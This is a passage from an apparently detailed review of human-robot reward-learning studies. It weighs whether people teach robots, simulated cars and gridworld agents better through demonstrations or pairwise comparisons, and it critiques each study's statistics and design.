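These participants controlled the arm directly, without a keyboard or joystick, but their extra demonstrations still did little to improve the learned reward. Even with direct control, demonstrations may be uninformative if the person can't attend to four goals at once, or if the software incorrectly infers which goals she was attending to. The study didn't test pairwise comparisons, so it can't show whether they would have worked better.

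### The effort of demonstrating and comparing

The later study by Merker and colleagues used comparisons for the same coffee task. Its 12 participants answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks in every condition. In half the conditions, the robot told them which feature it was unsure about. These explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), reduced the workload (p = 0.002) and made the comparisons easier to answer (p = 0.002). However, some people disliked focusing on one feature. One wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the other features, and another preferred to balance all of them.

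Merker and colleagues' workload comparison with the earlier study only uses the conditions with explanations. It also includes an overall score without physical demand.

| Measure | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The difference in physical workload is large, which is unsurprising because one group pushed a robot arm around while the other watched runs and picked one. This difference accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload. Merker and colleagues found no clear difference in the rest of the workload, which includes mental demand and frustration.

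With 12 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap in overall workload from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to about 18 points in favour of comparisons. The earlier paper gives a slightly different workload for the same condition, 25.6 instead of 24.2, but the gap would probably still not be significant with the higher figure.

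The two groups did different jobs. Demonstrators stood next to a real arm and gave three demonstrations per task, averaging about 17 seconds each. The other group watched simulated runs, because running arbitrary trajectories on a real robot could be dangerous. Merker and colleagues considered filtering out the unsafe runs, but the robot would then have shown only acceptable behaviour, and rewards learned from such examples tend to overrate behaviour that people reject. Comparing runs on a real arm might have been more tedious. The Fetch participants' complaints about waiting suggest that delays can spoil the experience even when answering takes almost no physical effort.

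The people in the two groups also differed. The demonstrators were older on average (28.5 years against 23.8) and rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7. A difference in workload between the groups could partly reflect who was in each one.

Both studies scored the learned reward in a similar way, but Merker and colleagues compared only workload between them, so their results don't show whether 20 comparisons teach a robot more than six hand-guided demonstrations. The comparisons also started from a belief the software had derived from earlier demonstrations, with one feature neglected on purpose, so they refined what the robot had learned from demonstrations, as in the Fetch study.

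### Mixing in corrections

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) also let people teach a Franka arm by hand. Their system accepts corrections as well, in which the person fixes one part of the arm's motion by pushing or pulling it as it moves.

A neural network assigns a reward to each state, so the system doesn't need a list of features. The software trains the network by turning every kind of feedback into comparisons. For a demonstration, it creates slightly distorted copies of the person's run and trains the network to score the original higher. This resembles Jonnavittula and Losey's advice to compare a person's run only with similar ones. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original motion and distorted copies of the correction.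 For an ordinary comparison, it trains the network to score the chosen run higher. The software trains three networks this way and asks about pairs of runs on which they disagree.

Fifteen people took part. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep its distance from the user, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person used four systems, in varying order, and gave each system six pieces of feedback.

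| System | Feedback | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations | Copies actions directly, without a reward |
| Adversarial IRL | 6 demonstrations | Learns a reward, then uses reinforcement learning |
| A method designed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons | Copies the demonstrations, then learns a reward from comparisons and uses reinforcement learning |
| Mehta and Losey's system | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons | Learns a reward, then computes the best trajectory |

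Participants could also have corrected the arm with the two demonstration-only systems. But after two demonstrations, the arm was still so far from doing the task that they chose to keep demonstrating all of it.

Mehta and Losey measured regret as the plain difference in reward between the ideal run and the robot's final run. Their system had lower regret than the other three methods when the task was to stay away from the user. On the other two tasks, it beat adversarial IRL and the Atari method, but they report no significant advantage over behaviour cloning. Each result comes from only five people.

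The study is good evidence that this system learns well from very little feedback, but poor evidence about comparisons, because the system also used corrections and a different learning method. The Atari method used a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, much as DemPref does, and still did worse on all three tasks. The mixture may not be the reason, since six pieces of feedback are very few for a method that relies on reinforcement learning and starts without any features.

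Participants also preferred Mehta and Losey's system to adversarial IRL and the Atari method for future use. Longer waits may again have played a part, since those two methods took more than 15 minutes on average from the first lesson to the finished run, while the other two took about ten. Ratings of how easy it was to give feedback did not differ significantly between the four systems, and people found six hand-guided demonstrations about as easy as a mixture that asked for only two.

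None of these user studies has one group teach an arm with demonstrations alone and another with comparisons alone, using the same learning method. Mehta and Losey tested both versions of their system, with six demonstrations or six comparisons, but the 15 teachers were simulated. The version that combined demonstrations, corrections and comparisons had lower regret than either. Corrections alone also did better than either, which Mehta and Losey attribute to teachers giving them step by step as the robot improves. They don't report a test between demonstrations alone and comparisons alone.

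Another of their simulations showed a weakness in DemPref. They had 500 simulated people each give one demonstration and ten comparisons, with rewards that depended on three features. When the robot knew all three, DemPref did better than their own system. When it knew only two, DemPref got worse as it received more answers, because it attributed choices based on the missing feature to the other two. The Fetch study avoided this problem because participants' instructions matched the robot's three features. If a participant had also cared about smooth movement, for example, the 15 comparisons might have misled the robot.

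Guiding an arm by hand can also make some runs impossible to demonstrate, as the joystick did in Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example. Mehta and Losey mention a person who can't reach the far side of a table but can still compare two runs that cross it.

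## Do demonstrations win in driving simulators?

No study seems to have had people teach a simulated car by demonstrations alone and also by comparisons alone, though the search for this report was limited and did not reach work from 2025 and 2026. The claim that demonstrations win in driving is therefore an inference. Most adults can already drive, so they should have a high β_D when driving, and demonstrations carry more information than comparisons when β_D is high. The evidence supports parts of this argument, but it also shows that people who drive well may not want their car to drive the way they do.

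### What was one demonstration worth in simulation?

Before their Fetch study, Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks. In Driver, a car travels down a two-dimensional highway, and the features are its speed, its heading and its distances from the lane centre and from other cars. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad safely. Fetch Reach is a simulated version of the arm task.

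Palan and colleagues picked the true weights for each task and started DemPref with zero, one or three demonstrations. They ran each condition eight times and measured the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights.

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons alone for the same accuracy | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 | Faster learning, but only over the first 10 comparisons |
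| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 | Faster learning |
| Fetch Reach | 10 | 20 | Slower learning, though still faster than with none |

One demonstration therefore replaced about 20 comparisons on Driver, 25 on Lunar Lander and 10 on Fetch Reach. (Palan and colleagues describe runs of 25 comparisons, so it isn't clear how they arrived at the figures of 30 and 35.)

Palan and colleagues attribute the Fetch result to the arm being much harder to demonstrate on than the car or the lander. However, all of these demonstrations came from an optimizer that was given the true weights, and it may have found poorer runs for the arm, which has more complicated controls. The result is therefore not evidence that demonstrations do best where people find control easy.

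The missing denominator in DemPref's update could also explain the pattern. Without it, the update favours weights that point in the same direction as the demonstration's features, and each extra demonstration narrows the belief around that direction. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.6). If the best possible run has features (3, 4), many demonstrations of it would push the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights towards 0.96. On a task where the best run has features (4, −3), the similarity would move towards 0.28, even though the demonstrator made no mistakes. Three demonstrations could then help on one task and hurt on another for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to demonstrate.

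Another simulation by Palan and colleagues shows how much optimizer-made demonstrations can differ. For Driver and Lunar Lander, they generated 100 demonstrations and kept the best and the worst, judged by how accurately the system learned from them. They compared standard DemPref with the extension that uses rankings. With the worst Driver demonstration, standard DemPref needed far more than 25 comparisons to match 10 rounds of the extension. With the best one, it needed about 20. Some of the extension's advantage may come from the fact that a ranking of three runs can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, while a choice between two runs provides at most 1.

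None of these simulations included a condition with demonstrations alone, so they can't show which type of feedback would work better if a person had to choose one. They do suggest that in driving, far fewer questions are needed when a demonstration is added to a series of comparisons.

### How do people want to be driven?

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car to drive as they do, an assumption behind most work on learning driving styles. They recruited 15 licensed students with an average of about five and a half years of driving experience. The simulator had a steering wheel, a brake and a gas pedal in front of a projection screen.

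Participants practised for 5 to 10 minutes, until they felt they were driving as they normally would. They then drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights. In a later session, they sat in the simulator as passengers while an autonomous car performed some of the same tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

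Basu and colleagues did not tell participants that one of the driving styles was their own. In pilot sessions, some people had recognized their driving from quirks the simulator caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. The researchers therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway.

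*Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) gives the full results. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. The preferred styles were significantly more defensive overall (p = 0.0121), as measured by a score that averages features such as the gap to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

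The p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test had 60 degrees of freedom, which implies about 61 pairs of scores from only 15 people, and scores from the same person are unlikely to be independent. The gap also depended on the task (p = 0.0101) and was significant in only two tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast from behind, and stopping at a light before turning left.

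In a simpler lane-changing task, participants on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. Several had driven more defensively than any of the other cars, including the "defensive" one. One participant, while watching her own driving, complained that the car had left more room than she would have.

Having only four styles to choose from does not seem to explain the overall preference for defensive driving. If participants' own scores average roughly 0, as normalized scores usually do, choosing at random would have produced a shift towards aggressive driving on average and on three of the four tasks.

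Participants also misjudged their own style. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which style was theirs. The defensiveness of their preferred style correlated strongly with the defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs (r = 0.86), but the correlation between believed and actual style was 0.40. Basu describes this as little correlation, which seems too strong, because participants had some idea of how they drove.

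### Why can good steering teach the wrong reward?

A driver with excellent control can reproduce her own habits accurately. If she prefers a different driving style as a passenger, the reward-learning algorithm will assign high confidence to the wrong reward.

Suppose a car can follow the one ahead at a gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds. Under a "brisk" reward these gaps earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and under a "cautious" reward they earn 0, 0.5 and 1. A woman drives according to the brisk reward but wants her autonomous car to drive according to the cautious one. The learner initially gives each reward a probability of 0.5, knows her β_D and assumes that her driving shows what she wants.

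| β_D | She leaves 1 second | She leaves 2 seconds | She leaves 3 seconds | Average belief in "cautious" after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 1% | 0.05 |

With poor controls, she sometimes leaves a long gap by accident, and the learner gives each run little weight. With good controls, she nearly always leaves a 1-second gap, and a single demonstration lowers the learner's belief in "cautious" from 0.5 to 0.007. More demonstrations would increase the error, because averaging removes her accidental slips but not her habit of leaving a short gap. If she answers as a passenger, a comparison between the 1-second and 3-second gaps would usually shift the belief in the right direction. With a β_C of 1, she would choose the 3-second gap 73% of the time.

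It is less clear how much this problem matters in practice. Six of Basu's 15 participants never preferred a style other than their own, so their demonstrations might have taught a style they found acceptable. The study also replayed participants' driving and compared styles, but didn't train a car on anyone's demonstrations. It therefore shows a gap between how people drive and how they want a car to drive, but doesn't measure the regret of a learned reward.

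Clearer instructions might close some of the gap. Basu and colleagues told participants to drive as they would on actual roads, not as they would like to be driven. They suspect that people might not be able to demonstrate the style they want, but they created the aggressive and defensive cars by demonstration, so at least someone could produce a chosen style on purpose. However, participants had a poor sense of their own driving, and a driver who already thinks she leaves plenty of room may see nothing to change. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to drive normally, then to drive as they want to be driven, and then to ride in cars trained on each set of runs.

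The simulator also took some effort to drive. When Basu and colleagues asked participants to rate its similarity to their everyday driving from −3 to +3, the most common answer was +1. Several found the brakes or steering difficult, and those with a year or less of driving experience could not use it properly. Even with a familiar control like a steering wheel, licensed drivers may not have a high β_D in a simulator.

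### How well do comparisons work for driving?

In several studies, people have taught simulated cars using only comparisons. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), 70 comparisons were enough to teach safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the software chose only the steering. Participants had very similar preferences, although two seemed to want a slightly more aggressive car.

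In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers to answer 100 comparisons each, with each comparison chosen based on the participant's earlier answers. In each comparison, a human-driven car moved into the middle lane and the participant picked the better of two responses by an autonomous car. They then tested how well the learned reward predicted each participant's answers to 75 more comparisons. Adding a feature learned by a neural network to four hand-written features raised accuracy for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%.

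This result suggests that hand-written features often miss something that matters to drivers, which would also be a problem when learning from demonstrations. It doesn't show whether comparisons or demonstrations work better, and testing how well a learner predicts further comparisons would favour one trained on comparisons.

Katz and colleagues also found that highly informative comparisons can be absurd. One comparison generated to maximize information gain was between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. A driver's choice between them would reveal little about her preferences in ordinary driving. The researchers therefore showed only runs that were optimal under some plausible set of weights, and chose pairs of weights that were both likely and clearly different.

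Comparisons can also track preferences that change during a drive. In a 10-person study reported in both Basu's and Bıyık's theses, each question was a chain of connected comparisons. A participant could let another car merge in the first part, then lose patience and choose to overtake it in the next. The software learned two sets of weights for each person from 50 of these questions. Most participants gave high ratings to runs based on the learned weights and lower ratings to runs based on altered or random weights. The two sets were very similar, which Bıyık attributes to legal driving covering only a small part of all possible rewards.

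If most people want roughly the same legal driving, a learner could infer most of what a person wants from one competent demonstration, even a stranger's. The remaining differences between people would be small, and Basu's participants failed to show them in their own driving.

### Asking why as well as which

The main weakness of comparisons is that each answer provides little information. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which is a chapter of Basu's thesis, describes an attempt to learn more from each question without asking anyone to drive. After choosing between two runs, participants are asked which feature was most responsible for their choice. The seven features included speed, distance from the lane centre, distance from other cars and a preference for the right lane.

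Choosing one of two runs and naming one of seven features gives 14 possible answers, so each answer can provide up to 3.8 bits instead of 1. The software assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward, which is its weight multiplied by how much the two runs differ on it. If one car is much faster but the participant hardly cares about speed, she would probably name another feature.

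Ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type, and could skip any they were unsure about. For each of 10 new road situations, they chose between two runs, one based on the reward learned from comparisons alone and the other on the reward learned with feature questions. They chose the run based on feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it matched what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in the car.

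The extra questions may have improved the comparisons themselves. In a pilot study with a few people, the estimated β_C was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with feature questions. At these values, people choosing between runs that differ in reward by 1 unit would pick the better run 83% and 99.6% of the time, respectively. One likely reason is that the software chose pairs that differed in only a few features to make the follow-up question useful, and this also made the pairs easier to judge. Participants in the main study mostly agreed that the feature questions helped them compare, giving an average rating of 6.3 out of 7.

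Both methods were limited to 20 questions, but each question with a follow-up required two answers. A fairer test of effort would have given the plain method more comparisons, or given both methods the same amount of time. The study also had no demonstration condition. Its introduction argues, citing Basu and colleagues, that people's driving would teach the wrong reward, so the study assumes that demonstrations are a poor option in driving without testing this.

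In this study's simulations, letting simulated users skip feature questions they were unsure about improved learning. Strangely, the learner did much worse when it chose its questions using a more realistic model of the user that accounted for possible skips. It then did about as badly as with no feature questions at all. The researchers suspected that accounting for skips interacted poorly with their volume-removal score.

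### Demonstrating one move at a time

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of people teaching a simulated car well by demonstration, though its user study had no steering wheel. The paper presents a method for a robot to recognize when it has received enough demonstrations. The robot samples many rewards from its current belief and calculates the regret of its planned behaviour under each. In the user study, it stopped asking for demonstrations once it was 95% confident that its regret was at most 0.3.

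Eleven people aged 18 to 55 taught an agent through an online interface, in three rounds of a driving task and three of a gridworld. A demonstration was a single move in a single situation. In the driving rounds, the participant chose whether the car should go straight, turn left or turn right. This format removes nearly all the difficulty of control, so participants only have to decide which move to make.

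In the driving task, participants wrote their own reward by giving a number to each of the three lanes, to collisions and to dirt patches. A person who wanted to keep right and avoid accidents might give the lanes values of 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, collisions −10 and dirt −5. In the gridworld task, the researchers supplied the reward and asked participants to guide the agent to a goal quickly while avoiding bad squares.

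Trinh and colleagues compared their method with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the planned behaviour has not changed over three demonstrations. The other reserves every fifth demonstration and stops when the planned behaviour agrees with all the reserved ones.

| Stopping rule | Driving: situations demonstrated | Driving: rating (1–5) | Gridworld: situations demonstrated | Gridworld: rating (1–5) |
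|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that regret is low | 25% | 4.15 | 22% | 4.31 |
| No change over three demonstrations | 69% | 3.00 | 45% | 3.47 |
| Agreement with held-out demonstrations | 60% | 4.00 | 64% | 4.00 |

Trinh and colleagues' method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not significant. It also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than it had in simulation, where the software picked situations at random. They suggest that people picked more informative situations. If so, demonstrations have an advantage that the usual models of information gain leave out, because in those models the person responds to a given situation and doesn't decide what to teach.

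On average, 8% of the driving demonstrations and 14% of the gridworld ones were not the best move under the reward the person was supposed to be teaching. In a separate simulation, the method remained over 95% accurate until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal, so it could probably handle these error rates. The two tasks also differed in their layout and available moves, so the difference between 8% and 14% doesn't show that driving is easier to teach or that people follow their own rewards more faithfully in driving.

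Participants didn't have to steer, so poor steering can't explain the 8% error rate. They may have clicked the wrong move, planned badly or failed to work out which moves followed from their own reward numbers. The low error rate also doesn't mean they taught the car to drive as they would like, because Trinh and colleagues counted a move as correct if it followed the reward the participant had written. Someone who gave the fast lane a 3 might have given it a 1 after riding in the car.

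## What happens in gridworlds when demonstrating is made hard on purpose?

Ghosal and colleagues followed their simulations with a study of seven people, who taught a computer agent on a coloured grid. Participants gave demonstrations under time pressure but made comparisons slowly and with plenty of support. The software learned the rewards better from demonstrations when it estimated each person's reliability, β, than when it assumed a β of 1. This result compares two ways of interpreting demonstrations, but the researchers report no test of demonstrations against comparisons.

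### Why use a gridworld?

In Trinh and colleagues' driving task, participants wrote their own rewards. Researchers can instead give participants a reward to teach, which is easy to state in a gridworld. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), for example, participants saw that a blue ball was worth 4 points, a green ball 2, a red ball −2, lava −3 and each step −0.1.

When the true reward is unknown, researchers have to judge the learned reward indirectly. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, for example, participants chose between runs based on two learned rewards. Robot studies can also use a known reward. *CRED* defined one in its instructions for a tabletop task, so the researchers could report the median correlation between learned and true rewards, which was 0.97 for their comparison method and 0.75 and 0.51 for two others.

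A small board also lets software calculate regret exactly. Ghosal and colleagues' board has 100 squares, and a run lasts at most 25 steps, with four possible moves at each step. A program can find the best behaviour by working backwards from the last step, which takes only about 10,000 move evaluations. For a robot arm, researchers usually have to settle for the best run an optimizer finds.

In a gridworld, the researcher can also change how hard the agent is to control without changing the task. The agent can either wait for each key press or move at fixed intervals, while the board, the rewards and the possible paths stay the same. By contrast, switching a robot from keyboard control to hand guidance changes much more than the difficulty, including which demonstrations a person can produce.

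However, a study with assigned rewards would miss a problem like the one with Basu's drivers, whose driving habits differed from what they wanted as passengers.

### Steering at six moves a second

Ghosal and colleagues' participants were 21 to 58 years old, with an average age of 28. They used the 10-by-10 board from the simulations, where a reward gives each of the four tile colours a value. The bottom-right corner was the goal, and reaching it within 25 steps earned a 250-point bonus. Because of the bonus, the best path always ended at the goal, but it wasn't always the shortest, since a detour could avoid bad colours or collect good ones.

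Participants demonstrated by steering the agent with the arrow keys. The agent took six steps a second and kept moving in the same direction if they didn't press a key in time. They could study the board and the reward for as long as they liked before starting, but a full run of 25 steps then lasted just over four seconds. All 25 demonstrations together took less than two minutes of steering.

For comparisons, participants saw two finished runs traced on the board and pressed a key to pick the better one. They had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each run took on each colour. The screen showed the values of the colours for both types of feedback.

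After practicing with both interfaces for as long as they liked, participants each gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons. They worked in blocks of five, with a different reward for each block, and the interface signaled every change of reward. The same five rewards were used for both demonstrations and comparisons.

Sliding produces errors that the Boltzmann model doesn't account for. In the model, every step is a separate choice, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. But a player who presses a key half a second late slides three tiles, however much reward that loses.

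Suppose she slides over three red tiles when she meant to turn onto tiles worth 0. The learner is deciding whether red is worth −1 or 1, and initially gives each value a probability of 0.5. If it considers only the value of the next tile at each step and assumes a β_D of 1, it treats the slide as three deliberate choices of red, and its probability that red is worth −1 falls to 0.05. With a β_D of 0.2 instead, the probability falls only to 0.35. A low β_D reduces the error caused by sliding, even though it doesn't model sliding correctly.

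### How did the software estimate each person's β?

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to a person's feedback on four known rewards, using the same method as in their simulations. They then gave the software her feedback on a fifth reward, but not the reward itself, and calculated the regret of the behaviour it learned. They set aside each of her five rewards in turn, which made five trials per person and 35 in total.

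For comparisons, the calculation can be simple. Suppose she answers 20 comparisons in which one run is always 1 unit better, and she gets 17 right. The best-fitting β_C is the one that predicts 85% correct answers:

1 / (1 + e^−β_C) = 0.85, so β_C = ln(17/3) ≈ 1.7

If she gets all 20 comparisons right, the estimate of β_C has no finite value, because a higher β_C always fits better. The software then needs an upper limit on β_C, and a high limit would make its inference overconfident if she made a mistake on the next reward. This matters because Ghosal and colleagues found that people answered the comparisons close to optimally.

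Demonstrations give the software more data than comparisons do. Twenty runs of around 20 moves contain about 400 choices, although a slide can turn one lapse into several of those choices. In the simulations, the method estimated β with an average error of 0.054 for demonstrations and 0.060 for comparisons. However, the simulated people had a fixed β, whereas real people may get better with practice or steer worse when the reward is complicated.

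Calibration also took a lot of feedback. The software used 20 demonstrations to estimate β_D and only five to learn the new reward. Calibrating could still be worthwhile if one calibration works for many rewards, but someone teaching a machine a single task might do better to give 20 more demonstrations of that task.

Estimating β this way also requires people to pursue a reward chosen by the researcher. That is easy on a board that shows the point values, but Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult elsewhere. They suggest estimating β from feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but they didn't try this in the study. With little feedback, it may be hard to tell a clumsy person with ordinary wishes from a skilled person with unusual ones.

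### What did the estimates improve?

The researchers compared the estimated β with a default of 1 for learning from demonstrations, learning from comparisons, and letting the software choose between the two.

| Feedback used | Estimated β against β = 1 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Software chose between the types | Better | 0.0001 |

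In the first two rows, both learners had the same feedback from the same people and differed only in how heavily they weighted it, so the p-value of 0.34 isn't evidence that comparisons worked badly. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that people answered comparisons so well that modelling their errors could improve little. A β of 1 would have underestimated how reliably these people answered, but in the simulations, too, such underestimates raised regret only slightly.

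In the last row, β also affected which feedback the software used. People had given all their answers before the analysis, so the software presumably picked from the recorded demonstrations and comparisons. With a β of 1 for both types, it would have treated the rushed demonstrations and the careful comparisons as equally reliable. The estimates could have helped by leading it to pick comparisons, by making it draw weaker conclusions from demonstrations, or both. The test doesn't separate these effects, although in simulation the choice of feedback mattered more when comparisons were the reliable type.

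The p-values are probably too small. The researchers ran a paired t-test, apparently on all 35 trials, as if each came from a different person. But someone who steers badly under one reward is likely to steer badly under the others, and each person's trials also share calibration data.

A rough correction is to average each person's five trials and test the seven averages. Even if a person's trials were no more alike than trials from different people, the p-value for demonstrations would be about 0.05. If differences between people accounted for a fifth of the variation in the benefit, the p-value would be about 0.12 for demonstrations and about 0.017, still significant, for choosing between types. The evidence that estimating β helps is therefore weak for demonstrations alone and stronger for when software chooses between types, though it comes from only seven people.

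### Did comparisons beat demonstrations?

People answered comparisons almost perfectly and steered badly enough for the estimates to matter. This doesn't show that comparisons worked better, because even accurate answers may carry too little information to learn a good reward. There were 1,000 candidate rewards, and identifying one takes about 10 bits. Five comparisons provide at most 5 bits, even if every answer is perfect. Five demonstrations record up to 125 moves, and a player who slides past a few turns may still make many informative ones. Five good comparisons might be enough, since low regret doesn't require finding the exact reward, but their accuracy alone doesn't show that they are.

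Some of the comparisons may also have been easy because they were uninformative. In the simulations, no colour was worth more than 1 point per step, so colours could change a run's total by at most 25 points in either direction. If the values in the user study were on that scale, the 250-point bonus would have decided any comparison in which only one run reached the goal. Everyone would get such a comparison right, and the software would learn nothing about the colours from it.

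The screen also made the runs much easier to compare. Suppose red is worth −2, blue 1 and the other colours 0, and both runs reach the goal. One run has 3 steps on red and 12 on blue, for a total of 6, and the other has 1 on red and 6 on blue, for a total of 4. The participant can read the counts, add up the points and pick the first run without looking at the board. A person judging how close a robot arm comes to a laptop has no such counts or point values.

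Ghosal and colleagues therefore made demonstrating harder and judging easier at the same time. This suited their test of whether estimating β helps when the two types of feedback differ in reliability. It is less suitable for measuring the effect of awkward controls, because nobody steered with easier ones. Having the agent wait for each key press would have shown how much of the error came from time pressure. Some error would probably have remained, since people would still have needed to plan a route that avoided the bad colours and reached the goal in time.

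The fixed order is another confound. By the time participants started comparing, they had steered through five runs under each reward and seen how the colours affected their scores, which may have made the comparisons easier. They may also have been tired by then, although they could take breaks, so the order could have favoured either type of feedback. Palan and colleagues avoided this problem in the Fetch study by varying which system came first.

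A larger study, *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), found that people don't always consider comparing easier than steering. The researchers asked 72 people to give feedback on a lunar lander that had to come down upright between two flags. Each person answered five questions for each of four kinds of feedback, including flying the lander with a keyboard and choosing the better of two videos. The researchers balanced the order of the four kinds across participants, using every possible order.

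Comparisons took significantly longer than demonstrations, and participants were less confident in their answers (p < 0.01 for both). The difference in time is partly due to the format, since a comparison involved two videos and a demonstration only one flight. Participants did not rate either method as significantly more mentally demanding. Demonstrating came first in the overall ranking and comparing second.

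Koppol and colleagues did not train a lander on any of this feedback, so they can't show which kind would have taught it better. A person may be confident in a poor landing, or hesitate between two videos and still choose correctly. But the study gives us reason not to assume that keyboard control is always a burden. Participants in the Fetch study had complained about using a keyboard to control a robot arm in three dimensions, whereas the lander had only four possible actions.

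### Can people demonstrate in order to teach?

The Boltzmann model assumes that a demonstrator is trying to earn as much reward as possible. Someone who knows that she is teaching may instead choose a run because it is easy to interpret. Awkward controls could also remove this advantage of demonstrations.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested this on small grids where steering was easy. In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. The researchers told everyone where the reward was. They paid one group for reaching it and the other according to how well a partner, who didn't know where the reward was, did after seeing their runs.

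The teaching group tended to pick routes that pointed to the right goal early, even though reaching the goal would have revealed its location anyway. For a goal in the upper right, for example, going up first is clearer than going right first, which could also lead to the goal in the lower right. The teaching group entered two of the goals from the revealing side an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group (p < 0.001).

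In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a board with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (worth 0) or dangerous (worth −2), and white tiles were always safe. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who were teaching went out of their way to cross safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and sometimes looped back and forth between them. The teachers revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others (p < 0.01). The detours carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same (p = 0.80).

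Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' runs to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. Overall, it came closer to the true reward with the teaching group's runs.

Teaching can help even a learner that isn't designed to expect it, as a small example shows. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the goal, one over white tiles and one over orange. Orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the person never makes a steering error. If orange is dangerous, she takes the white route. If it is safe, someone who is just doing the task picks a route at random, while a teacher always takes the orange one.

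| What the learner sees | Its belief that orange is safe | When a doer produces it | When a teacher produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange route | 1 | Half the time when orange is safe | Always when orange is safe |
| White route | 0.33 | Always when orange is dangerous, half the time when it is safe | Only when orange is dangerous |

The learner treats both people as doers. On average, the log probability it gives to the true reward rises by 0.31 bits with a doer and 0.71 bits with a teacher. The learner moves towards the wrong answer only when the person takes the white route although orange is safe, and the teacher never does this. A comparison between the two routes also provides 0.31 bits if the person picks at random when she is indifferent. She could also teach by always choosing orange when it is safe, but the software decides which routes she can choose from, whereas a demonstrator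 can plan one long route that crosses every safe colour on the board.

The standard calculations of information gain leave this out, so they may underestimate how informative demonstrations are when control is easy. If so, demonstrations would become more informative than comparisons at a lower β_D than calculated, if people know they are teaching.

The benefit may depend on the assumptions built into the learner. Ho and colleagues prevented their algorithm from assigning a positive value to any colour. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that someone who kept looping over orange tiles liked orange, when they were showing that orange was safe. The same behaviour could mislead a robot that has to learn both what people like and what they merely tolerate.

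A learner designed to interpret the person's run as teaching could learn the full 1 bit in the example, since the white route would then prove that orange was dangerous. But in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), a learner of this kind did worse with real people's teaching demonstrations than one that interpreted them literally. The paper's explanation is that people don't teach quite as the model predicts, and that the literal learner is less sensitive to the difference. Ho and colleagues had also seen teaching that their model didn't predict, such as people swerving on the way to the third goal. It therefore seems safer to encourage people to teach but have the software interpret their runs literally.

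Awkward controls probably make this kind of teaching harder, because a detour meant to convey information takes planning and precise steering. Ghosal and colleagues told participants that they were helping an artificial agent infer a reward, which gave them a reason to teach. But each run lasted only about four seconds, and a running on-screen score may have encouraged participants to play for points instead. Neither study varied the controls, so it is only a plausible guess that people teach less under time pressure.

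Software that estimates β from demonstrations could even give less weight to those that people designed to be informative. When Ho and colleagues fitted the standard model to their participants' runs, its noise setting for people doing the task corresponded to a β of 50 for seven of the eight rewards and 25 for the other. For people who were teaching, β was lower on four of the eight, and on one it was 3.3 instead of 50. The teachers took detours on purpose, but the model could explain them only as error, which lowered its estimate of β.

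## Does the difficulty lie in the controls, the person or the questions asked?

Robot arms are not inherently hard to demonstrate on. Palan and colleagues' participants struggled with an arm they steered from a keyboard, while Ghosal and colleagues' participants steered badly even on a simple board because the agent moved six times a second. A different controller, more practice or better-chosen comparisons could change which type of feedback teaches a machine more, even if the task stays the same.

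### One arm, three kinds of control

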